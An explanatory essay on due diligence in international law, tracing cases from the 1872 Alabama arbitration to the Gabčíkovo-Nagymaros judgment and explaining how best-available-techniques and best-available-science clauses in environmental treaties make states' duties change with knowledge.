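# Due diligence in international law as a standard that changes with knowledge, and its use for evaluating AI capabilities

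## What due diligence means, and its origins from 1872 to 1996

In international law, due diligence is the degree of care that can reasonably be expected of a state, in the circumstances, when it carries out an obligation. The standard matters most when private people cause harm that no government ordered, as when a factory pollutes a river that flows into another country or a crowd storms a foreign embassy. The state is responsible for its own failure to take due care, rather than for every harmful act by people in its territory. This spares it from liability for everything they do, but prevents it from ignoring the use of its territory to harm neighbouring states.

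In business, the phrase means the checks that a buyer makes on a company before purchasing it. The international lawyer Samantha Besson (2023) warns in *Due Diligence in International Law* that the two meanings have little in common. The closest precursor she finds to the legal standard is the *diligens pater familias* of Roman law, the careful head of a household, who is related to the "reasonable person" of modern private law. A tribunal that applies due diligence asks, in effect, what a reasonable state would have done. Lawyers now ask that question in many fields. In *La diligence due en droit international*, Penelope Ridings (2024) lists cybersecurity, human rights, global health and the development of artificial intelligence among them. She wrote the paper to propose the subject to the International Law Commission, a group of experts elected by the United Nations General Assembly to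 codify and develop international law.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that have joined it. Customary international law, which has no single text, consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. When two states take a dispute to a court or to arbitrators, the decision binds only those two states. An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from a body with authority to ask one. For example, the UN General Assembly may ask the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, for an advisory opinion. The opinion itself is not binding, but it carries great weight because in it the judges interpret existing treaties and custom, which are binding.

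Lawyers also separate primary rules from secondary rules. Primary rules set states' obligations, such as protecting foreign diplomats. Secondary rules determine whose conduct counts as the state's, and whether a state that breaches an obligation must stop, apologise or pay compensation.

### Whose act is it?

Under the secondary rules that the Commission completed in 2001, a state commits a wrong when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of soldiers, police officers and other officials is attributable to the state, even when they exceed their orders, but the conduct of private persons ordinarily is not. Due diligence concerns the state's own act or omission in connection with a private crime, and does not make the crime itself attributable to the state.

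The *Janes* case of the 1920s shows the difference. A claims commission between the United States and Mexico was dealing with the murder of an American in Mexico. As French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, recount, the commissioners held the culprit liable for the killing and the Mexican government liable for something else, its failure to prosecute and punish him diligently. (The ILA, or International Law Association, is a private society of international lawyers.)

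According to Besson's history, medieval practice often held the whole group responsible for what any member did, whether or not its leaders were at fault. Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, tied responsibility to the ruler's own fault. A ruler was responsible if he tolerated a crime that he knew about and could have stopped, or if he sheltered the offender afterwards. In 1758, Emer de Vattel distinguished the state's responsibility for its own organs from its duty to restrain its subjects. The positivist lawyers of the late nineteenth century wanted to drop fault from the law of states altogether and keep only responsibility for officials. Besson gives much of the credit for the survival of due diligence to arbitrators trained in Anglo-American law, who knew the idea of negligence from their own courts and kept using it.

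The argument over fault returned when the Commission drafted its articles on state responsibility. The Commission left fault out of the secondary rules, so the primary rule in question determines whether a breach requires intent to harm, carelessness, or only a failure to achieve a required result. The articles therefore contain no general definition of due diligence, and how much care a state owes depends on the particular duty.

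### Conduct and result

A surgeon promises her patient skill and attention, not a cure. She has an obligation of conduct, which she breaches by making too little effort, but not merely because the patient dies. A courier who undertakes to deliver a parcel has an obligation of result, which he breaches if the parcel never arrives, however hard he tried.

Article 22 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations contains both kinds of obligation. Agents of the host state may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of the mission. If a police officer enters without consent, the host state is in breach, even if it tried to keep its officers out. The host must also take all appropriate steps to protect the building against intruders. If a gang breaks in despite proper guarding, the host has still met this obligation. Due diligence is the standard for judging whether a state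 has met this second, protective kind of obligation.

The distinction comes from French private law and is usually credited to a 1920s treatise by the jurist René Demogue. In practice, it determined what a claimant had to prove. A patient suing a surgeon had to show what the surgeon did wrong, while the owner of a parcel only had to show that it had not arrived.

Roberto Ago, an Italian who was the Commission's special rapporteur on state responsibility in the 1970s, adopted the terms but distinguished the obligations by how precisely a rule fixes the means. In his draft Article 20, an obligation of conduct prescribed a particular course of action, while in draft Article 21 an obligation of result left the choice of means to the state. Under his draft Article 23, a state breached a duty to prevent an event only if the event took place. This nearly reversed the French scheme. A French lawyer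 would class a duty to protect an embassy by whatever steps are appropriate as a duty of effort, but under Ago's scheme it belongs with the obligations of result because it leaves the means open and aims to prevent an event. Besson equates Ago's obligations of conduct with due diligence, though the wording of Article 23 suggests otherwise.

James Crawford, the last rapporteur on the subject, urged great caution about the classification in 1999, and the Commission dropped it. According to Ridings, the Commission ultimately treated due diligence as a matter for primary rules and as a standard that varies by context. Modern usage is close to the French one.

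The boundary is also less firm than the examples of the surgeon and the courier suggest. In paragraph 175 of its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ said that the line between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is not impermeable. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, offers a reason in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (Oyarzábal, 2026). Once a primary rule has settled what diligence requires in a given setting, carrying out that conduct is itself the result the court looks for, so "conduct and result converge in the assessment". One practical difference remains, which is that a state that took every required step has not breached an obligation of conduct, even if the harm still happened.

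### The Alabama arbitration, 1872

The first major due diligence case concerned warships. Britain declared itself neutral during the American Civil War, but agents of the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, bought ships from British builders. A Liverpool yard built one of them under the number 290, and American diplomats repeatedly warned the British government about her purpose. She left without guns, took on her armament near Terceira in the Azores from two supply vessels from Britain, and became the raider *Alabama*. According to the introduction to *The Geneva Award in the “Alabama” Claims (1872)*, she captured and destroyed seventy American vessels.

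In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain and the United States agreed to send the American claims to five arbitrators, one named by each of them and one each by Italy, Switzerland and Brazil. The treaty gave the arbitrators three rules to apply. The first requires a neutral government to use due diligence to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out a vessel that it has reasonable ground to believe will make war on a country with which it is at peace. The second forbids it to let either side use its ports as a base for naval operations against the other. The third requires it to use due diligence to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from violating these duties. Britain denied that these rules had been law during the war, but accepted them for the case in the interest of good relations.

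The two governments had not defined due diligence, and they immediately disagreed about what it meant. In a pleading that The Gazette reproduces, British counsel pointed out that none of the rules required a neutral to prevent the forbidden acts "under all circumstances whatever". This was a sound argument for an obligation of conduct, half a century before the concept got its French name. Britain also argued that a neutral need only take the care that governments ordinarily take in their own domestic concerns. The arbitrators rejected that standard. In their award, printed in The London Gazette, they held that a neutral must exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" to which its failure may expose the warring parties.

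The arbitrators applied this standard to the *Alabama*. The British government had been warned in time to act, but it took no effective preventive measures and issued its detention orders too late for anyone to carry them out. Its later pursuit of the ship failed, and British colonies then admitted the ship to their ports instead of seizing it. Britain argued that its law gave it insufficient means of action, but the arbitrators did not accept this as a justification. Their decision has mattered ever since because it means that a state cannot reduce its international duty by keeping its own laws weak. If it lacks the powers to prevent the harm, it must give itself those powers.

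The ruling on another raider, the *Shenandoah*, is less famous but shows the method better. She left London as a merchant ship, the *Sea King*, and became a warship only near Madeira. The arbitrators found unanimously that Britain had not failed in its diligence up to that point. At Melbourne, however, she secretly took on recruits in the port, and the arbitrators held by three votes to two that the authorities there had been negligent. Britain therefore owed nothing for what the ship did before Melbourne but was liable for everything she did afterwards. The damage was of the same kind in both periods, so Britain's liability depended on what its officials had done about a danger in front of them.

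The tribunal awarded a total of 15.5 million dollars in gold, by four votes to one. The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, dissented, although he also found against Britain over the *Alabama* itself, for his own reasons. He complained that the treaty left a "vague and uncertain term" for others to define. He argued that a government answers for its subjects' breaches only when one can reasonably expect it to prevent them. It can stop men who recruit openly, he reasoned, but it may fail to detect a secret scheme however diligent it is. It can claim that excuse only if it has been diligent.

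Cockburn's version has held up fairly well. Taken literally, the tribunal's standard of "exact proportion to the risks" depends only on the danger to others, not on what the neutral state is able to do. When governments wrote rules on naval neutrality at The Hague in 1907, they kept the duty to prevent the fitting out of warships but required a neutral to use "the means at its disposal". Later courts have considered both the size of the risk and the capacity of the state.

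Between 1890 and the 1930s, claims commissions worked out similar limits in disputes about injured foreigners. In *Wipperman*, the commission rejected a claim over an attack by indigenous people on an American in a remote coastal area of Venezuela, reasoning that a state isn't responsible for wrongs by individuals if it uses reasonable diligence to prevent them. The nearest authorities in *Boyd* were fifty miles away, which counted in Mexico's favour. In *Chapman*, the victim, a consular official, had told the authorities of a threat, and this counted against Mexico. French and Stephens draw a list of factors from these decisions that includes the state's actual control over the area, the predictability of the harm and the importance of the interest at stake.

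### Sovereignty and smoke

The Island of Palmas award of 1928 supplied a reason for the duty. The United States claimed a small island south of the Philippines as Spain's successor, while the Netherlands relied on its long exercise of authority there. Max Huber, the sole arbitrator, gave the island to the Netherlands. He wrote that a state's exclusive right to act as a state within its borders has "as corollary a duty" to protect, within its territory, the rights of other states and of their nationals. Other governments may not send their own police into the territory, so they depend on the local government to prevent injuries that come from it.

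*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), credits the award with linking due diligence to reasonable care. That goes a little beyond Huber's passage, where he named a duty of protection but did not set a level of care. The outcome of the case also did not depend on that passage. The award did add a basis for the duty in territory, which applies in peace as well as in war.

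The Trail Smelter arbitration extended the idea to pollution. The smelter processed zinc and lead at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border, and its fumes drifted down the river valley into Washington State. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments set up a tribunal to decide about later damage and how the smelter should operate in future. Each government appointed a scientist to assist the tribunal.

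The arbitrators toured the valley and heard months of evidence. They then told the governments that they would have to base any permanent decision made by April 1938 on data they considered "inadequate and unsatisfactory". The governments gave them over two more years, according to the text of the decisions in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards, *Trail smelter case* (1941). In the meantime the tribunal imposed a temporary regime on the smelter and awarded 78,000 dollars for damage between 1932 and 1937, a figure from the case summary by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law.

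In their final decision, in 1941, the arbitrators held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is of serious consequence and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada had to ensure that the smelter's operation complied with this rule.

Lawyers disagree about whether Trail Smelter was a due diligence case. In an earlier book that he and French quote, Stephens reads it as one because the arbitrators considered Canada's capacity to limit the damage through better emission controls. That reading is open to some doubt, because Canada had accepted international responsibility for the damage in the 1935 convention, so the tribunal never had to ask whether the Canadian government had been careless in supervising a private company. The tribunal also ordered the smelter to refrain from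 causing any damage through fumes in Washington, which sounds like a duty to achieve a result rather than merely to take care. It is safer to conclude that the case established what a state must not allow across its border, how serious the harm must be and how well it must be proved, but left others to define how much care a state must take.

### Knowledge and means

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain took Albania to the new ICJ in the court's first contentious case. The judges could not establish who had laid the mines. But they found that Albania kept a close watch on the strait and that lookouts on its coast could have seen the minelaying, so they inferred that Albania must have known about it. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania still had time to warn approaching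 ships. It warned nobody, and in 1949 the Court held it responsible.

The judgment contains the now-standard formula that no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" to violate other states' rights. UNIDIR takes two conditions from the case, that the state knows of the potential harm and that reasonable action by the state has a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The judges held that control over territory does not by itself prove that a government knew what was happening there. But because that control also puts evidence out of the victim's reach, they allowed Britain to prove knowledge by inference from circumstances.

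The English text makes the dictum's knowledge requirement look clearer than it is. Ridings points out that the word "knowingly" has no counterpart in the French version of the sentence. This can matter a great deal, because a government that must act only on what it knows has some reason to stay ignorant. Oyarzábal insists that due diligence has historically covered what a state ought to have known if it had been as vigilant as a good government is expected to be. The dictum's scope is also unclear. It could support a general duty of good neighbourliness, but French and Stephens doubt that later practice does, because the standard has developed so differently across fields.

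There was no such doubt about the facts in the Tehran Hostages case. On 4 November 1979 militants overran the American embassy in Tehran and took the staff hostage. In its 1980 judgment, the Court divided the events into two phases. In the first, the militants were private persons and their attack was not attributable to Iran, but Iran was still responsible for its own inaction. Its authorities knew of their obligations under the Vienna Convention, had received urgent calls for help from the embassy, and had the means to respond. In February 1979, after an earlier attack on the embassy, they had returned it to the Americans within hours. The second phase began when Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, publicly approved the occupation and decreed that it should continue. From then on the Court treated the occupation as an act of the Iranian state.

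The judgment therefore shows both routes to responsibility in one set of events. It also made capacity relevant alongside knowledge, so a government that knows of an attack but is unable to stop it is in a different position from one that could stop it but does nothing.

### The environment beyond borders, 1996

In 1994 the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Several states argued that such weapons would be unlawful because of their effects on the environment. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the Court did not find that environmental law prohibits their use, but it said that states must take the environment into account when judging whether a use of force is necessary and proportionate. It also recognised that states have a general duty towards the environment outside their own borders. They must ensure that the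 activities they control respect it, both in other countries and in areas that no state controls.

The last words widened the older law considerably. The Trail Smelter tribunal had dealt with harm to one neighbour's fields and forests. The Court now also treated harm to places such as the high seas and Antarctica, which have no owner to bring a claim, as a legal matter. Governments had stated the principle in nearly the same language in the Stockholm Declaration of 1972, a political text, and the judges treated it as part of general international law. Although the opinion itself is not binding, a customary rule binds states whether or not a court has described it.

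Ridings lists the opinion among the decisions that confirm due diligence. On its own, the opinion gives only modest support, because the Court did not use the term in that passage or explain how much a state must do to "ensure" respect for the environment.

No one had yet explained how the care required of a state might change over time. Suppose that a government licensed a chemical works in 1950 with the best filters then on the market, and that in 1990 toxicologists found the fumes far more dangerous than anyone had thought. None of these decisions settles whether the government must revisit the licence. The Alabama formula suggests that it must, since a greater risk calls for greater care, but the arbitrators applied it to a danger that everybody understood from the start. In Corfu Channel, the only question about knowledge was whether Albania knew about the mines. Huber held that the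 conditions for keeping a right can grow stricter as the law develops, but he was speaking of title to land. The Trail arbitrators came closest when they postponed their ruling until they had better measurements, but they were deciding the case of one smelter and set no general rule about later discoveries. By 1996 the clearest provisions on this were in treaties, whose drafters had begun to tie a state's duties to techniques and scientific findings that they expected to change.

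## Best available techniques and best available science in treaties

A pollution treaty that names the equipment factories must install will probably be out of date within a decade, because engineers will have built something better. Updating it is slow, since each government usually has to ratify the new text. Since about 1992, drafters have often instead obliged states to require the "best available techniques" (BAT), or to act on the "best available science", so that the duty changes whenever the techniques or the science do.

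### The definition in the OSPAR Convention

Appendix 1 of OSPAR's *Convention for the Protection of the Marine Environment of the North-East Atlantic* (1992) contains an early and detailed definition of best available techniques. The commission that runs the convention claims, in OSPAR's *Best Available Techniques (BAT) & Best Environmental Practices (BEP)*, to have pioneered the concept internationally. That claim is fair for the detailed definition, but a 1979 convention on air pollution had already referred to the best available technology that is economically feasible.

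Under Appendix 1, BAT means "the latest stage of development (state of the art)" of processes, facilities or operating methods that have shown themselves practically suitable for limiting discharges, emissions and waste. "Techniques" covers the way people design, build, maintain, operate and dismantle a plant as well as its machinery, so an excellent filter that nobody cleans would not qualify. To identify the best available technique, states must give special consideration to five things:

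- comparable methods that someone has recently tried with success
- advances in technology and in scientific knowledge
- economic feasibility
- time limits for installation in new and existing plants
- the nature and volume of the discharge

The drafters then stated that what counts as BAT for a given process "will change with time" as technology, economic and social factors, and scientific understanding change. They introduced this with "It therefore follows", treating it as already implied by the definition. Economic factors could in principle relax the standard, but cheaper equipment and better knowledge of the harm will usually tighten it.

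Using best available techniques (BAT) is not a complete defence, because the parties must apply additional measures if BAT does not lead to "environmentally acceptable results". The convention pairs BAT with "best environmental practice", which it defines as the most suitable combination of control measures and strategies. The term "best environmental practice" also appears in the regulations on exploring the deep seabed.

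At the chemical works that a government licensed in 1950, the old filters therefore stop being BAT once better ones have been shown to work at a feasible cost. The toxicologists' discovery in 1990 counts separately, as a change in scientific knowledge. How soon the works must change remains open.

### Who decides, and at what cost

The OSPAR parties define BAT together for each industry, in a commission where every party has a representative. They try to reach unanimity, but if they can't, a three-quarters majority is enough. A decision becomes binding after 200 days, but only on parties that voted for it or later accepted it. Parties that voted for it can withdraw their acceptance within the 200 days. Recommendations are not binding.

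The parties can amend Appendix 1 by the same majority. The amendment applies after 200 days to every party that has not objected, provided that three-quarters of the parties have voted for it or accepted it. An amendment to the main text needs a unanimous vote and then ratification by at least seven governments, and it binds only those that ratify it. The drafters put the technical criteria in the appendix, which is easier to amend than the main text.

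The two later global treaties give the individual state more discretion. The Stockholm Convention deals with persistent organic pollutants, chemicals such as dioxins that last for years, travel long distances and build up in living things. Its definition of BAT is nearly the same as that in a 1996 EU directive on industrial pollution (Centre for International Law, *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, 2001). The conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all member states, adopts guidelines that each state "should" take into consideration. Under an annex, BAT is not meant to prescribe any specific technique, because the right one depends on the installation, its location and local conditions.

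Under the Minamata Convention, adopted in 2013 to control mercury, parties "shall" take the conference's guidance into account (Council of the European Union, *Minamata Convention on Mercury*, 2013). This wording is firmer than the Stockholm Convention's, but the state itself determines whether a technique is accessible to the operator of a given plant.

The word "available" makes cost part of the standard. Under both global treaties, a technique is available if industry has developed it on a scale that makes its use economically and technically viable, considering costs and benefits. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. On the natural reading, a regulator first discards the techniques that are too expensive and then picks the most effective of the rest.

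The Minamata definition measures cost "for a given Party or a given facility", so a smelter in a poor country may lawfully use a less effective method than one in a rich country. But a technique can be available whether or not anyone uses or develops it inside the country. A government therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that no local firm makes the necessary filter, much as Britain could not rely on the weakness of its own laws in the *Alabama* case.

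### New knowledge and old plants

These duties can become stricter when engineers find a better way to control a known pollutant, or when scientists find that an unregulated chemical is dangerous. The Stockholm Convention has a separate procedure for the second case. Any party can propose a chemical. A review committee then screens the evidence against set criteria, such as a half-life in water of more than two months, and prepares a risk profile. If the committee concludes that global action is warranted, it studies possible controls and makes a recommendation to the conference, which decides "in a precautionary manner". Lack of full scientific certainty does not block a proposal. The parties amended the annex on unintentional by-products in 2009, 2015 and 2017.

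The guidance on techniques changes more informally. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Unintentional POPs guidance documents*, specific sections get periodic updates for particular industries. In 2009 the parties to a separate regional protocol on the same pollutants, under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), moved three parts of a treaty annex on BAT into a guidance document. This made the material easier to revise, but guidance usually has less legal force than an annex.

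OSPAR's parties also set aside old measures. In 2020 they set aside two decisions from 1990 and 1995, and in 2024 they did the same with a 1993 recommendation on mercury from dentistry (OSPAR, 2025).

Treaties require less of existing plants than of new ones, because rebuilding a working furnace costs far more than designing a new one well. Under the Stockholm Convention, states must require BAT at new plants in the main source categories, such as waste incinerators, within four years of the convention's entry into force for them. For existing plants, they need only "promote" it. The Minamata Convention gives states five years to control new sources of mercury emissions to the air and ten years for existing ones. States can choose among five options for existing sources: BAT, a numerical goal, emission limits, a strategy covering several pollutants at once, or "alternative measures". The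 objective is "reasonable progress" in reducing emissions over time.

OSPAR sets no general period, but its commission writes a timetable into each decision where appropriate. The owner of the 1950 chemical works would therefore face quite different demands under the three treaties, even though all three use the term BAT.

### A coal plant in the European Union

The EU uses best available techniques (BAT) to set numerical emission levels. Under its Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, officials gather data from working plants and write a reference document for each industry. A forum of member states, the industries concerned and environmental groups gives an opinion on the document. A committee of member states then votes, and the European Commission adopts the core of the document as "BAT conclusions". National authorities must set permit limits that keep a plant's emissions under normal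 operating conditions within the levels in those conclusions.

The conclusions for large combustion plants, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/2326* (2021), include these ranges for coal plants with a thermal input of 300 megawatts or more:

| Pollutant, yearly average | New plant | Existing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide, pulverised-coal boiler (milligrams per cubic metre of flue gas) | 10–75 | 10–130 |
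| Mercury, coal other than lignite (micrograms per cubic metre) | below 1 to 2 | below 1 to 4 |

Suppose an existing plant with a pulverised-coal boiler, running for most of the year, averaged 180 milligrams of sulphur dioxide in 2016 and met the directive's fixed limit, which was generally a monthly average of 200 milligrams for plants of that size. The Commission published the first version of the conclusions on 17 August 2017, and the directive gives existing plants four years to comply. *EU air pollution rules for Large Combustion Plants remain valid*, from the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, accordingly gives 17 August 2021 as the final date.

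By that date the plant had to cut its sulphur emissions by at least 50 milligrams, or 28 per cent. The operator could choose the method, because the listed techniques are neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. If the company had built an identical plant in 2018, that plant would have had to emit no more than 75 milligrams from the start.

The directive lets an authority grant a limit weaker than the upper figure where a plant's location or technical features would make the cost disproportionate to the environmental benefit. A separate exception covers larger plants designed to burn local lignite, a low-grade brown coal, if they can show that they cannot meet the standard range for technical and economic reasons. If it has an existing desulphurisation system, such a plant may emit 3 per cent of the sulphur dioxide in its untreated gas, up to 320 milligrams.

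The previous reference document for these plants dated from 2006, so the revision took eleven years, although the directive's preamble sets a target of eight. Poland challenged the 2017 decision, arguing among other things that the emission levels were disproportionate and based on unrepresentative data. In *Poland v Commission* (2021), the General Court annulled the decision, but only because the member states had voted under the wrong majority rule. The court did not need to examine Poland's other arguments, according to the law firm CMS's *BAT conclusions for large combustion plants annulled*. It kept the standards in effect for up to twelve months, and the Commission readopted them unchanged in November 2021.

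### Science clauses

A science clause requires officials to base decisions, such as how many fish a fleet may catch, on the best available science. It applies at an earlier stage than BAT, which governs the techniques a plant must use.

An early example is Article 61 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires a coastal state managing fish stocks in its own zone to take into account the "best scientific evidence available to it". Article 119 has a similar phrase for the high seas. The words "to it" weaken the clause, because a state that has never surveyed its waters has little evidence available. The word "knowingly" in the *Corfu Channel* judgment raises the same problem. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement largely fixes the problem for the species it covers. It drops "to it" and requires states to collect and share data and to be more cautious when information is uncertain,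 unreliable or inadequate.

In Article 4(1) of the 2015 Paris Agreement, the parties aim for global greenhouse gas emissions to peak as soon as possible and then fall rapidly "in accordance with best available science", so that emissions and removals balance in the second half of the century. This is a collective aim that does not specify each country's share. Neighbouring provisions connect it to individual states by requiring each party to prepare successive national targets, each going further than the last. Every five years, the parties together take stock of progress in the light of equity and the best available science. Article 4(1) does not name a body to state what the science is, and governments mostly rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

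The agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, often called the High Seas Treaty, does create such a body. Governments adopted it in June 2023, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026, 120 days after the sixtieth ratification. Article 7 lists the use of the best available science and scientific information among the treaty's general principles, alongside relevant traditional knowledge of Indigenous Peoples and local communities. A state that proposes a protected area on the high seas must base its proposal on such knowledge. A Scientific and Technical Body elected by the conference of the parties then assesses the proposal. The conference decides by consensus, or by a three-quarters majority if it cannot reach consensus.

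### Trust, capture and delay

Treaty clauses that require the "best available" techniques or science let a duty become stricter without a new treaty, but somebody has to determine what is "best" at a given moment, and other states have to believe them. Where nobody has that role, each government can pick the studies or price estimates that suit it. An agreed assessment body reduces this problem, but states can contest its membership and mandate, and it publishes only every few years.

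Industry influence is harder to deal with. Operators know best what their plants can achieve and at what cost, and they have an interest in understating the performance and overstating the cost. A regulator who depends on their data may label whatever most firms already do as "best". The EU's lignite exception shows how a standard can be adjusted to suit particular plants, although a power station built beside a lignite mine may have no other practical fuel.

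The usual protection is to include other groups in the discussions, as the EU does with environmental groups in its forum. The definitions also help. Under OSPAR's criteria, one comparable plant's recent success with a cleaner process counts as evidence, even if every other operator calls the process impractical. Ranges are another weakness, because an authority can write the laxest figure into every permit. The EU addressed this in 2024 by amending the directive to require the strictest limits that a plant can achieve with BAT.

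Guidance on best available techniques can come late. The Minamata Convention's *Guidance on best available techniques and best environmental practices to control releases* (2024) records that the parties adopted guidance on mercury releases to land and water only in 2023, ten years after the treaty. Published guidance can also stay in place after the techniques it describes have been superseded. Outsiders treat such documents as authoritative too. The ICJ consulted an EU document of this kind when it considered a Uruguayan pulp mill in 2010.

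The treaties arguably define best available techniques by the state of the art, not by the latest guidance. On this reading, the guidance is only evidence of what the best techniques are, and a government that knows of a better affordable technique cannot use an old edition as an excuse. This reading is correct for OSPAR and at least reasonable for the two global treaties. It works less well in the EU, where the adopted conclusions are the legal reference for permits and operators are likely to object if an official demands more than the conclusions contain. A pause between editions also has some value, because a company that has just spent heavily on a desulphurisation unit needs some assurance that it will not have to replace it the following year.

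Even a fully current document, like the definition itself, would cover only techniques that engineers have already shown to work. BAT does not by itself oblige anyone to invent a cleaner process. If every available method of making a product is dangerous, the remedy has to come from other rules, such as OSPAR's additional measures or the dates in the Minamata Convention after which states may no longer allow certain mercury products.

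## The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros judgment of 1997

The OSPAR Convention states that best available techniques will change with time. The 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to dam the Danube was less explicit, with three short and rather vague articles on water, nature and fishing. Twenty years later, the ICJ had to decide what those articles required, now that scientists knew more about rivers and governments had adopted a large body of environmental law.

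### The dispute over the dams

The Danube forms the border between Slovakia and Hungary for 142 kilometres. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) describes a plan to hold the river back in a large reservoir at Dunakiliti and send most of it down a bypass canal to a power station at Gabčíkovo, on the Czechoslovak side. The station would run mainly in "peak mode", releasing water when demand for electricity was highest. A second dam at Nagymaros, more than 100 kilometres downstream in Hungary, would even out the surges. Czechoslovakia and Hungary were to share the costs and the electricity equally.

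Work began in 1978. The parties slowed it in 1983 at Hungary's request, and in February 1989 they agreed to speed it up again. By that spring the Gabčíkovo dam was 85 per cent complete. In May, amid strong public criticism, the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros. It then halted preparations to close the riverbed at Dunakiliti, and in October it abandoned Nagymaros.

Czechoslovakia could not fill the canal without Dunakiliti, which was in Hungary. It therefore designed "Variant C", a dam about ten kilometres upstream on its own territory, and began building it in November 1991. Hungary gave notice in May 1992 that it was terminating the treaty. In October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the water through the canal, which returned it to the main bed. Slovakia took over the works and the dispute when it became independent in January 1993.

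Hungary asked the Court to declare that it had been entitled to stop work, that the diversion was unlawful and that the treaty had ended. Slovakia asked for the opposite on all three points. In September 1997 the Court found both sides in breach. Hungary had no right to abandon the works, and Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build Variant C but not to put it into operation. The Court held that the treaty was still in force and that the two states had to negotiate how to carry it out.

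### Why the plea of necessity failed

Hungary's main defence was a "state of ecological necessity". Necessity belongs to the secondary rules. It excuses a state for breaking an obligation, but the obligation still exists. The state must show that its act was the only means of protecting an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must also not have seriously harmed an essential interest of the other state or helped to cause the situation.

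The judges readily accepted that the region's natural environment was an essential interest of Hungary. They repeated their 1996 statement that states must ensure respect for the environment of other states. The plea failed on three other conditions: the peril was not certain enough, Hungary had other means of dealing with it, and Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether Hungary had seriously harmed an essential interest of Czechoslovakia.

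Hungary feared that groundwater would sink along the old riverbed and that erosion below Nagymaros would damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. But a committee of its own Academy of Sciences had reported in 1989 that nobody knew enough about the risks and that it could not be certain the harm would occur. The International Court of Justice held that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough. It added that a distant danger could count as imminent only if it was already certain to materialise.

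Hungary could also have tipped gravel into the river regularly to offset the erosion, or treated river water for Budapest, although that would have cost more. And it had contributed to the situation by signing the treaty and then, in February 1989, agreeing to accelerate the work. Given these findings, the judges saw no need to decide which side had the better science.

The Hungarian judge, Herczegh (1997), complained in his dissent that the Court stressed respect for the environment but gave ecological considerations only "a very modest place" in its findings. That fairly describes the ruling on 1989. But there is good reason to apply a strict test to a plea of necessity, because the state is asking to be excused from a promise on which its neighbour has spent heavily. An uncertain risk can still count for a great deal in the separate question of how much care the state must take while keeping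 the promise.

### How new norms entered an old treaty

A state may leave a treaty if circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way that the parties did not foresee. Hungary also argued that the growth of environmental science and law was such a change. The Court replied that these developments were not completely unforeseen, since Articles 15, 19 and 20 of the treaty allowed the parties to take such changes into account.

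Article 15 required the parties to ensure, "by the means specified in the joint contractual plan", that the dams did not impair the quality of the Danube's water. Article 19 covered nature protection in similar terms, and Article 20 required appropriate measures to protect fishing interests. The joint contractual plan was a technical document containing details such as the flow of water into the old riverbed, and the governments could revise it without rewriting the treaty. Slovakia itself told the Court that the project had changed several times since 1977 and could have changed further.

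In paragraph 112 the judges held that the same three articles that kept Hungary bound also required both states to take new environmental norms into consideration when they agreed on the means to be specified in the plan. The treaty was therefore "not static", and what both states had to do under it could change as new norms emerged.

The ruling was seriously limited because the Court described the obligations in Articles 15, 19 and 20 as general, and said that the parties had to make them specific by consulting and negotiating in good faith. Neither government could decide alone that the river needed a certain flow and hold the other to it. The negotiations went badly, and Slovakia asked the Court for an additional judgment in 1998. It withdrew from those proceedings only in 2017.

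### Paragraph 140

Later lawyers most often quote paragraph 140, where the judges turned to how the parties should run the project in future. The judges first said that the parties must take current standards into consideration when evaluating the environmental risks. They derived this rule from Articles 15 and 19 of the treaty, which imposed a continuing duty to maintain water quality and protect nature. In their view, a continuing duty of that kind was "necessarily evolving".

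The Court then stated more generally that new scientific insights and a growing awareness of risk had led states to develop new norms and standards over the previous two decades. States had to take the norms into consideration and give the standards "proper weight", both when they planned new activities and when they continued old ones. In this case, that meant Hungary and Slovakia had to "look afresh" at the environmental effects of the Gabčíkovo plant, and in particular find a satisfactory solution for the volume of water released into the old bed.

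An operator therefore cannot rely on a project having been lawful when it started. But taking a norm into consideration requires less than complying with it, so a government that weighed a new standard honestly and gave reasons for departing from it might still satisfy the paragraph. The judges also did not list the norms they had in mind. *Norms, Standards, and the Elusive Nomenclature of the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Judgment* (2022) points out that the Court accepted Hungary's central factual claim, that environmental law had developed, but not the legal conclusion Hungary drew from it.

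It is also unclear how far the rule applies beyond this treaty. The first part of paragraph 140 rests on Articles 15 and 19, while the sentence about new and continuing activities refers to states in general. Later courts have used that sentence, and the ICJ relied on the paragraph in its climate opinion, reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The paragraph uses the phrase "vigilance and prevention", not the term "due diligence".

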